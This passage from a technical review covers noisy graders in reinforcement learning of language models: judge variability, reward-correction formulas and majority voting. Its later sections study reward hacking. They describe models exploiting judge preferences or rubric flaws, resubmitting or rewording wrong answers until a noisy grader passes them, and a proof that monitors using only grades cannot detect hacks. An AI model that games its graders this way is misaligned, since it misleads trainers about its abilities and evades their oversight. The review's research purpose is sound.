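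Majority votes give a rough idea of how much of a judge's error is random. In an experiment from *Rating Roulette*, three judges each decided three times whether a summary was consistent with its source article. If every verdict were independently right with the same probability $a$, a majority of three would be right with probability $a^3+3a^2(1-a)$. The table compares this prediction with the majority votes' accuracy against human labels.

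| Judge | One verdict | Majority, if errors were independent | Majority, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 78.1% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 89.0% | 80.6% |

Voting gave Llama about half of the gain expected if its errors were independent, and Qwen about an eighth of the gain expected for it. Qwen, the most accurate judge, therefore made the most repeatable mistakes. The expected gains are approximate because they are based on accuracies averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, and a judge may be better at recognising one kind than the other.

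### The same answer in different words

A judge that always gives the same text the same score may still change its score when the wording changes. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured this with 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. The judges, all run at temperature zero, scored each plan five times without changes and then scored 55 versions that kept the content but altered the wording, layout or order.

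For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, the variance was 0.42 across exact repeats and 1.10 across the reworded versions. The second figure also includes repeat noise, so rewording added about 0.68. Gemini 3 Flash had no variance across exact repeats, but up to 1.72 across rewordings. In one case, changing the order in which the plan discussed the travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5.

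Zheng and colleagues explain part of this variation with a model in which the judge estimates how satisfied each traveller $i$ would be, $u_i$, and gives that traveller a weight $w_i$. It makes an error $\delta_i$ in the satisfaction and $\eta_i$ in the weight, and $\epsilon$ stands for any other error in the score. If these three kinds of error are independent and average zero, and the satisfaction errors are also independent of one another, the variance of the score is

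$$\underbrace{\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_i)}_{\text{satisfaction}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i\eta_i u_i\Big)}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)+\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(\eta_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_i)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The weights affect the score only when a plan suits some travellers better than others. If two travellers have satisfactions of 0.9 and 0.3, moving 0.1 of weight from one to the other changes the score by 0.06. If both have 0.6, the score stays the same. Changing weights explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variance in Gemini's scores, so most of the effect of rewording had other causes.

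Zheng and colleagues also calculate how often such errors would give an answer's advantage the wrong sign. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and as large as the true differences in quality, the advantage of an answer one standard deviation above the average of a group of eight has the right sign about 86 per cent of the time. But it is doubtful that the errors are independent here. If a judge consistently prefers one order of presentation, the model being trained can learn to exploit that preference, and the errors then won't cancel over later passes.

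### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Some stable biases have no effect on training. If the same judge scores a whole group of answers a point too high, the group average also rises by a point, so every advantage in GRPO stays the same. GRPO doesn't remove a judge's preference for some answers over others. In tests on MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94 per cent of the variance in benchmark results to constant offsets between judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding questions can't remove the judge's contribution to a benchmark's uncertainty.

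Leniency can also hide differences between answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that supplied GRPO rewards for medical and scientific questions by checking each answer against a list of criteria. When a 3-billion-parameter judge assessed the whole list in one call instead of one criterion at a time, it marked more criteria as met, especially those early or in the middle of the list. Across both judges in the study, assessing the list in one call gave identical rewards to more pairs of answers in seven of eight settings.

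Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that more repeatable verdicts can be less accurate. Compared with true-or-false verdicts, ratings from 0 to 10 made repeated verdicts agree more often in seven of eight settings, but they lowered accuracy in all four settings with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

### Which graders come near to independent noise

Answer keys, rule-based checkers and unit tests make the least independent errors. They repeat their errors on the same answers, and in the leaky test suites a quick check could predict where. A judge that samples its verdicts makes more independent errors, mainly on questions where it is nearly undecided. At temperature zero it behaves much more like a fixed rule, and the results for summaries suggest that as judges become more accurate, a larger share of their remaining errors is stable. Human graders may also make random errors, but *Rating Roulette*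 notes that existing benchmarks don't record whether people would give the same grade twice.

Zhu and Kang are therefore right that random flips are a poor model of most practical graders. But recurring errors don't always cause large losses. The weak unit tests rewarded code with real bugs throughout training and still had little measurable effect on average performance, at least in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for a few passes.

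## Whether noise can be corrected or averaged away

A trainer who distrusts the grader can estimate its error rate and adjust the rewards to compensate, or grade each answer several times and average the grades so that errors cancel. Researchers have developed the first method in more detail, but it helps less than its derivation suggests because GRPO already makes most of the same adjustment.

### A reward that is right on average

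Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a method for training on mislabelled data. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the grade that the answer receives. If the error rates are constant, the average grade is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\text{FPR}+J\,r^*$$

Solving for $r^*$ gives what they call a surrogate reward:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

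With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, $J$ is 0.7, so the reward is 1.143 for a pass and −0.286 for a fail. A right answer passes 90 per cent of the time, so its average reward is $0.9\times1.143-0.1\times0.286=1$. A wrong answer passes 20 per cent of the time, so its average reward is $0.2\times1.143-0.8\times0.286=0$, and both averages match the rewards that a perfect grader would give.

The correction increases the variance of the rewards. If half the answers are right, a perfect grader's rewards have a variance of 0.25, and the surrogate rewards have a variance of 0.51 at $J=0.7$. With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4 ($J=0.3$), the variance is 2.75, or 11 times that of the perfect grader. For Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, Wang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of samples needed that is proportional to $1/J^2$. That factor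 is about 2 at $J=0.7$ and 11 at $J=0.3$.

On five Atari games, surrogate rewards computed from estimated error rates raised PPO's average score by 84.6 per cent when 10 per cent of rewards were wrong, and by 80.8 per cent when 30 per cent were. The method can help there partly because a game gives a reward at every step, so false positives can make a long game look better than a shorter, well-played one. Subtracting the false positive rate removes that bias. A language model usually gets a single grade per answer, so this bias doesn't arise.

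For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and estimate how often the grader mistakes each interval for another. The distributional reward critic (2024) extends this by training a network to predict how the observed rewards are distributed over the intervals.

### How GRPO cancels the correction

The surrogate reward is the ordinary grade, shifted by a constant and multiplied by $1/J$. The shift moves every reward in a group and the group average by the same amount. The multiplication stretches the distances from the average and the standard deviation equally. For a group with average grade $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the corrected advantage is therefore

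$$\hat A_i=\frac{(r_i-\text{FPR})/J-(m-\text{FPR})/J}{s/J}=\frac{r_i-m}{s}=A_i$$

In a group of eight answers of which the grader accepts five, the surrogate rewards average 0.607 and have a standard deviation of 0.692. An accepted answer gets an advantage of $(1.143-0.607)/0.692=0.77$, the same as it would without the correction. If $J$ were negative, the correction would reverse the sign of every advantage, but a trainer who knew $J$ was negative could swap passes and fails instead.

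Dividing the rewards by $J$ also divides the centred advantages by $J$, so at $J=0.7$ every advantage grows by 43 per cent. The random part of the update grows by the same proportion, so right answers are no easier to distinguish from the noise. The Adam optimiser then removes most of any constant factor in the update. If there is a KL penalty, the correction still changes its balance with the rewards, because it doesn't rescale the penalty. Under Adam, this has roughly the same effect as multiplying the penalty's weight by $J$.

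### Two corrections and an appeals process

Cai and colleagues acknowledge this cancellation and avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their backward correction takes each rollout's surrogate reward, subtracts the average for the *other* rollouts in the group, and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. For a group of eight, the result before the division is the centred advantage multiplied by $8/(7J)$. The backward correction is therefore much the same as training on uncorrected grades with the centred advantage and a different step size.

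The forward correction needs only the FNR. It replaces the advantage with

$$w = r-(1-\text{FNR})$$

so with an FNR of 0.1, an accepted answer gets +0.1 and a rejected one gets −0.9. A right answer averages $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$. If the FPR is 0.2, a wrong answer averages $0.2\times0.1-0.8\times0.9=-0.7$, which is $-J$. The update leaves right answers alone on average and makes wrong ones less likely, which raises the probability of right ones because probabilities sum to one. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected update is $J$ times the one a perfect grader would produce.

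However, the uncorrected grade has the same property. Subtracting any constant from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged, as Cai and colleagues note in an appendix. They argue that the constant still matters in practice because it interacts with clipping and small groups. The biggest difference is probably in groups where every answer gets the same grade, which ordinary GRPO ignores. Under the forward correction, if all eight answers in a group are rejected, each gets −0.9, so the model learns to avoid all eight.

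Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR with the random rechecks described earlier, which they call appeals. A tenth of the rejected answers go to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise right answers that rule-based checkers miss. If the estimate is 30 false negatives and the grader accepted 70 answers, the FNR is $30/(30+70)$, or 30 per cent, assuming all the accepted answers are right. The trainer repeats the estimate at every step and smooths it over time.

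They tested the method with a rule-based maths grader's own errors, training four models for one pass through the DeepScaleR problems. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests over five random seeds.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based grader | Model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
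| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the rule-based grader by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It needed only 8,255 calls to TinyV for the smallest Qwen model. With eight attempts per problem, it did better than the rule-based grader on two models and slightly worse on the other two.

Appeals alone lowered accuracy in three of the four models, even though they are meant to correct mistakes. The appeals checker's own errors may explain the drop. On 500 answers to MATH-500 problems, Cai and colleagues counted 168 false positives from a language-model verifier and none from the rule-based one. If the appeals checker was similarly lenient, it overturned some correct rejections and rewarded wrong answers.

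A lenient appeals checker also inflates the estimated FNR. Suppose the grader accepts 50 right answers and rejects 50 others, of which 10 are right. The true FNR is 10 in 60, or 17 per cent. If the checker overturns those 10 rejections and also 8 of the 40 wrong answers, the estimate is 18 in 68, or 26 per cent. In a separate test with known error rates, Cai and colleagues found that using a wrong FNR barely harmed the forward correction, as expected if the FNR only sets a constant that cancels on average.

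The cause of the gains is less clear. The paper is inconsistent about whether TinyV's verdicts on appeals only inform the estimate or also restore lost rewards. The comparison also changes both the correction and the advantage formula, so the formula may account for some of the difference.

### Noise that depends on the format

Cai and colleagues also tested a case that violated their assumption of constant error rates. They set the FPR to 0.2 for all answers and made the FNR depend on format, at 0.05 for ordinary answers and 0.45 for risky ones, such as decimals. A fixed rule determined each error from the problem, its key and the full text of the answer, so the same text always got the same verdict, but changing a word could alter the verdict.

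Uncorrected training left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 17.6 per cent, below its untrained score of 20.3. The model scored 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward correction. These are large gains, but the uncorrected result is surprisingly bad, given that $J$ was 0.35 even for the risky formats and Rad and colleagues' model still improved at a $J$ of 0.3.

Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar collapse in Cai and colleagues' tests of general ability. After uncorrected noisy training, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 55.0 to 33.9 per cent, while the forward correction kept it at 56.1. A weaker learning signal for maths shouldn't damage common sense that much, so the uncorrected runs were probably unstable. If so, smaller steps or the centred advantage might have helped as much as knowing the error rates. An uncorrected run with the centred advantage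 would have tested this.

### Replacing the standard deviation

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, keep the division but change what they divide by. They pay the surrogate reward, then divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that perfect grades would have had. If $\hat V$ is the variance of the surrogate rewards in a group and $\bar r$ is their average, the estimated variance of perfect grades is

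$$Z=\hat V-\frac{\bar r\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})+(1-\bar r)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2}$$

The second term is the variance that grading errors add. In small groups, subtracting it can leave a negative number. El Mansouri and colleagues use groups of five, and one of their graders has an FPR of 0.216 and an FNR of 0.324. At those rates, a group with four acceptances and one rejection gives $Z\approx-0.15$. The method then substitutes a small positive floor, which determines the size of the update.

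To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20 per cent of the training problems, or about 1,494 for the grade-school maths dataset GSM8K. They make half of the correct solutions wrong by altering their numbers, then count the grader's mistakes on the full set. This is simple, but the altered solutions may be easier to reject than wrong solutions the model writes itself. The estimate also stays fixed while the model changes during training.

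The graders in these tests were reward models, networks trained to score answers, with each score converted into a pass or a fail. For Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, the GRPO results were:

| Source of errors | No correction | Surrogate reward only | Surrogate reward and new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1 | 75.73 | 75.44 | 77.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
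| AceMath 7B reward model | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

El Mansouri and colleagues' algebra implies that the first two columns should be equal, but in one row they differ by 3.65 points. They interpret that drop as evidence that the surrogate reward does harm without the new divisor. The drop more likely reflects variation between runs, since each figure comes from one run. The full correction's gains of 2.15 to 2.81 points are smaller than that variation, although all three are positive.

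The results with the centred advantage are stronger. These runs made ten passes through the data, with flips at known rates. Without noise, Qwen3 0.6B reached 74.33 per cent and Llama 3.2 1B reached 65.69 per cent.

| FPR, FNR | $1/J$ | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 1.25 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
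| 0.2, 0.3 | 2 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 3.33 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 10 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The correction helped in all ten comparisons, by up to 15.5 points, so it probably has a real effect. But with the centred advantage, it only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Llama also did better with corrected noise than with perfect grades at the three lowest noise levels. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that Llama's clean run would also have benefited from larger advantages, which count for more relative to the KL penalty. Multiplying the advantages in a clean run by 1.43 would be an easy test of this.

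Their tests of clipping also suggest that the training settings mattered. The main experiments used no clipping. In shorter runs of 50 steps with Llama, at an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, the correction alone raised accuracy from 47.04 to 52.78 per cent. Standard clipping, which uses no information about the error rates, helped just as much on its own, raising accuracy to 53.79 per cent. Using both raised it to 58.81 per cent, so the correction still adds something to clipping.

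Larger models recovered less of the performance lost to noise. On a harder maths benchmark, with a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4, the correction raised Qwen3 4B's score from 24.87 to 31.58 per cent, compared with 52.24 per cent with clean grades. When reward models supplied the grades and El Mansouri and colleagues had to estimate the error rates, the correction added between 2.3 and 6.7 points on GSM8K. It added 1.5 and 0.1 points on programming problems.

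### Grading the same answer several times

Repeated grading adds information, provided that the errors are independent. If a judge has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging an answer, the majority of three independent verdicts is wrong with probability

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104$$

If a grader is wrong 20 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the error rate to 10.4 per cent, and taking the majority of five reduces it to 5.8 per cent. When the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are equal, a majority of three raises $J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$ from 0.6 to 0.79.

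Whether repeated grading saves money depends on how much an answer costs to write compared with grading it. As a rule of thumb, the number of answers needed is proportional to $1/J^2$. By that rule, training needs about 2.8 times as many answers as it would with a perfect grader if each is graded once, and 1.6 times as many if each is graded by a majority of three. But the majority takes three grades per answer, so it needs 4.8 times as many grades. On these figures, repeated grading saves money only if writing an answer costs more than about 1.7 times as much as grading it. Otherwise, it is cheaper to sample more answers and grade each once.

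If a judge makes the same mistake every time, taking a majority vote over its repeated judgements doesn't correct it. Suppose a judge always misjudges 15 per cent of answers and makes enough random errors on the rest to bring its error rate to 20 per cent. Taking the majority of three judgements lowers the error rate only to about 16 per cent. The judges in *Rating Roulette* showed the same limitation.

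Repeated grading can also hide errors when it is used to measure them. Wang and colleagues estimate error rates by collecting several observed rewards for the same action in the same situation, treating the aggregate as the true reward, and counting how often the observed rewards differ from it. This works for random noise. But if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the estimated error rate would be zero, however often the judge was wrong.

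### Larger groups and stored scores

Larger groups make the update less random by averaging over errors on different answers, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right. In the earlier example, where the FPR is 5 per cent and the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, that share is the same for a group of 8 as for a group of 64. The group of 64 is more likely to contain a right answer (47 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the group of 8), but it is also almost certain to contain a false acceptance. If the answer key is wrong, a larger group only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong update direction.

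Trainers can also store a judge's scores and reuse them when the same answer appears again. This saves money and prevents identical answers in a group from getting different rewards, but it makes random errors permanent. If a judge with a 20 per cent error rate grades the same answer ten separate times, it will get about eight right. If the trainer stores the first verdict and reuses it, there is a one in five chance that all ten will be wrong.

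This matters most for short answers, such as a single number or a multiple-choice letter, because long answers rarely recur word for word. A trainer could reduce the risk by grading an answer several times and storing the majority verdict instead of the first one.

### When error rates vary or nobody knows them

Correction formulas use one pair of error rates for every question, but real rates differ between questions and are rarely known. The variation is a bigger problem than not knowing the average rates, because with the centred advantage, a wrong estimate of $J$ changes the size of the update but not its direction, as long as the estimate has the right sign.

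Estimating $J$ separately for each question would probably take far more labelled answers than are available. At $J=0.7$, the bound that El Mansouri and colleagues prove calls for about 1,790 right and 1,790 wrong answers to estimate $J$ to within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives an estimate of about 200 of each. Collecting that many is practical for a whole dataset but not for every question in it, and they leave question-specific rates to future work.

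Differences between questions are harder to fix. Other things being equal, a question with $J=0.9$ produces an average update three times as large as one with $J=0.3$, and dividing both by the same number preserves the imbalance. If a question has a wrong answer key, its $J$ is zero or negative, so dividing by the positive average $J$ can enlarge an update that points in the wrong direction. When a tenth of the keys are wrong and the average $J$ is 0.9, the correction multiplies good and bad updates alike by 1.11. This helps explain why the forward correction did not repair wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's test.

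Errors can also depend on what an answer says. Cai and colleagues show what their correction then leaves behind. If $w$ is the weight an answer receives and $g$ is the gradient of its log-probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}[wg\mid r^*]=\mathbb{E}[w\mid r^*]\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid r^*]+\mathrm{Cov}(w,g\mid r^*)$$

The correction deals with the first term. The covariance is zero if the grader treats all wrong answers alike and all right answers alike. Egashira and colleagues' "python" grader did not, and a formula that uses only the grade can't correct for this unequal treatment.

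Cai and colleagues recommend making the grader harder to fool in such cases, or modelling its reliability for different kinds of answer. Both approaches require information about the answers beyond their grades, as does Yang and colleagues' method of replacing suspect keys.

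## How a model learns to exploit an unreliable grader

A model can learn to exploit a grader's errors only when they depend on what an answer says. If one kind of wrong answer passes more often than the model's other answers, training makes it more common in the next batch, which reinforces it again. The model doesn't have to notice the flaw or intend to cheat. Egashira and colleagues' models learned to write "python" through this process alone.

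### When hacks outgrow right answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a condition for this growth. They assume that the grader stays fixed and accepts every right answer, so each answer is right, a hack or rejected. They also assume that training takes very small steps along the exact gradient of the average reward, which removes the randomness of sampling.

Let $P_G$ be the probability of a right answer and $P_H$ the probability of a hack. The grader accepts a share $a=P_G+P_H$ of all answers, and hacks make up a share $h=P_H/a$ of those. For each kind of answer, let $v$ be the gradient of the log of its total probability, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that kind more likely. With $N$ standing for rejected answers, the ratio of hacks to right answers changes at the rate

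$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{P_H}{P_G}=a(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{(v_H-v_G)\cdot(v_G-v_N)}_{\text{leakage}}+\underbrace{h\,\lVert v_H-v_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

Hacks gain on right answers whenever the bracket is positive.

Hack bias arises because a hack gets the same reward as a right answer. As hacks make up a larger share of the accepted answers, the update moves the model further towards them, and the hack bias term is never negative.

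Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers. For example, if right answers tend to sound confident and the grader accepts wrong answers that sound even more confident, learning from the right answers also makes the hacks more likely. Negative leakage opposes hack bias and can outweigh it.

The simplest case has one right answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2h$, so hacks gain on right answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the most common correct method displaces the others in much the same way. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so the share at which hacks start to gain can be above or below a half, and can change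 during training.

Accuracy can improve even while hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers. Suppose the grader accepts 40 per cent of answers and a quarter of those are hacks, so 30 per cent of all answers are right. If acceptance rises to 60 per cent and the hacked share to 40 per cent, 36 per cent of all answers are right. If acceptance then reaches 70 per cent and the hacked share 60 per cent, only 28 per cent are right, although the reward has risen at each step.

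Moya and colleagues found all these patterns in a small simulated choice problem. When hacks initially made up 10 per cent of accepted answers, accuracy improved. At 30 per cent it improved and then declined, and at 50 per cent it declined from the start.

They also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were right. The experiment demonstrates hacking but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because the researchers had already trained the model on examples of the hack and put it in every prompt.

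### What the grades cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that studying the training record, however closely, can't be guaranteed to reveal hacks if the grader is the only source of information about correctness.

Suppose the grader accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, but only one is right and the other is a hack. The grader gives the same grades whichever is right, so with the same random choices, training produces the same answers, rewards, gradients and updates. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore classify A the same way in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

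The same argument shows that a monitor can't tell from the record whether there are any hacks at all. If A and B are both right, the record is again the same, so the monitor raises an alarm exactly as often without hacks as with them. No update based on the record can be guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making right answers rarer, because an update that achieves this in one world does the opposite in the other. More data from the same grader doesn't help, and the proofs also cover monitors that make random choices.

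These results rule out only a guarantee that holds for every possible division of accepted answers into right ones and hacks, including absurd divisions. Detection is still possible in practice, but it has to use knowledge that the grades don't contain. A monitor that can do arithmetic, for example, can reject a wrong sum without using the grader. An audit can also supply such knowledge, and Moya and colleagues base a correction on audits.

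A KL penalty limits how far the probability of a hack can move from its value in the starting model. For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. But the penalty restricts a move towards right answers in the same way as a move towards hacks.

### What a model can learn from random errors

If a grader's errors are independent and each answer gets one grade, a model can't learn to exploit them. With an FPR and an FNR of 10 per cent, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and any wrong answer earns 0.1. A wrong answer that passes by chance becomes more probable after the update, but it is no more likely to pass next time than any other wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* likewise distinguishes systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid, from random ones, which it can't.

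This protection disappears when some kinds of wrong answer pass more often than others, even if each verdict is still partly random. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, 5 per cent of precise wrong answers and 30 per cent of vague wrong answers. On a problem where precise answers are right 10 per cent of the time, their average reward is $0.1+0.9\times0.05=0.145$. Vague answers average 0.30 even if they are never right, so the updates favour vagueness. Precise answers get a higher average reward only when they are right more than about 26 per cent of the time. The incentive to exploit such a judge is therefore strongest on hard problems.

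A model can also exploit luck if it can submit an answer repeatedly. If a wrong answer passes with probability $f$ and each regrade is independent, the chance of at least one pass in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With a false positive rate of $f=0.1$, a wrong answer has a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independently graded tries, and a 65 per cent chance in ten. If the model gets the reward as soon as one try passes, resubmitting the same wrong answer up to ten times earns as much on average as submitting once and being right 69 per cent of the time, assuming a false negative rate of 10 per cent. The model can therefore learn to keep resubmitting, even though it can't control any single verdict.

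Ten tries also turn a fairly good grader into a poor one. With both error rates at 10 per cent, $J$ is 0.8 for a single grade. If an answer gets ten tries and needs only one pass, almost every right answer passes but so do 65 per cent of wrong ones, so $J$ falls to 0.35. Whether repeated grading raises or lowers the FPR depends on how the trainer combines the grades. Requiring at least two passes out of three reduces it from 10 to 2.8 per cent, while accepting any pass in three raises it to 27 per cent.

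Some training methods already allow retries. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), the model gets up to a fixed number of attempts, is told after each one whether it was correct, and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds within the limit. *ReAPO* (2026) also trains on retries and aims to reduce the expected number of failed attempts. *Learning to Correct* assumes a deterministic grader, so resubmitting the same answer gains nothing. A judge that samples its verdicts would break that assumption. Zheng and colleagues found that even a judge at temperature zero can change its score when the wording changes, so a model could retry by rewording the same answer.

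If a model can retry, it can exploit a noisy grader by resubmitting an answer until it passes. Sampling eight rollouts for a prompt doesn't create this problem, because each rollout receives only its own grade. A trainer who allows retries could penalise each submission. Reusing stored verdicts would stop a model from getting a new verdict on identical text, but the model could still reword its answer.

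### Training on a judge with a known preference

A model can exploit a grader's consistent preferences more easily than its random errors, because the same feature earns extra reward every time. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the judge tended to accept phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

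*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests how quickly a model finds known preferences added to a judge. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. A second copy of the judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B with each of the four bonuses on both instruction-following tasks and medical questions, for eight combinations.

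The model exploited the bonus in six of them. Hacking counts as starting at the first step where both the extra reward and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. The start ranged from step 68 to 478. The table gives the results for instruction following. An odds ratio above 1 means that early in training, the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. The final column is the score on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, where the untrained model scored 31.7.

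| Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 33.3 |
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The more a feature went with good answers, the sooner hacking occurred. The medical runs fit this pattern, with hacking at steps 68, 91 and 460 for odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57. This is probably because a model learning from good answers also picks up the feature that often comes with them, which resembles the leakage in Moya and colleagues' condition. But the comparison covers only six runs, and the features differ in other ways too.

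How easily a model can produce a feature also matters. When asked directly, Qwen3 4B produced the required format only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. The format was the only exploited feature that did not spread rapidly once hacking had begun. The researchers suggest that, in the two combinations without hacking, the feature was too rare for the model to find in time.

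Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a language-model agent to find when hacking began. It received the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. Across the six hacked runs, it dated the start of hacking more accurately than general-purpose coding agents did. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the agent could read the answers and draw on prior knowledge of good writing. The comparison included no runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

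### Weak and strong rubric judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) left the judges' own flaws in place in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results. Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17 per cent of medical criteria and 24 per cent of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8 per cent in both subjects.

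With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share the whole panel rejected. In medicine this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent, and in science from 63 to 75 per cent. With the stronger judge it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. With the weaker judge, the share in medicine also rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

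The rising share alone does not prove exploitation. A judge whose verdicts vary at random also keeps marking new criteria as met by mistake, and these mistakes make up a larger share of the new marks as real improvement slows. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, are better evidence of exploitation. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

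The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The mix barely changed during training. As with the leaky unit tests, training made existing kinds of error more common and did not uncover new ones.

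A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, strong judges preferred the trained model only when they used the rubric, and preferred the untrained model without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also agree closely with a better judge and still be easy to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Liu and colleagues then used them to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and scored the results with the reference judge.

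Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, measured before the judges supplied any rewards.

| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Did the reference judge's scores reveal hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Yes |
| 4B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Yes |
| 4B, first copied the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | No |
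| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Yes |
| 8B, first copied the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | No |

Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got top marks from them in most runs, while their scores from the reference judge fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it. Random scoring wasn't the cause, because the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Averaging removed the randomness of sampling a score but didn't change which answers the judge favoured.

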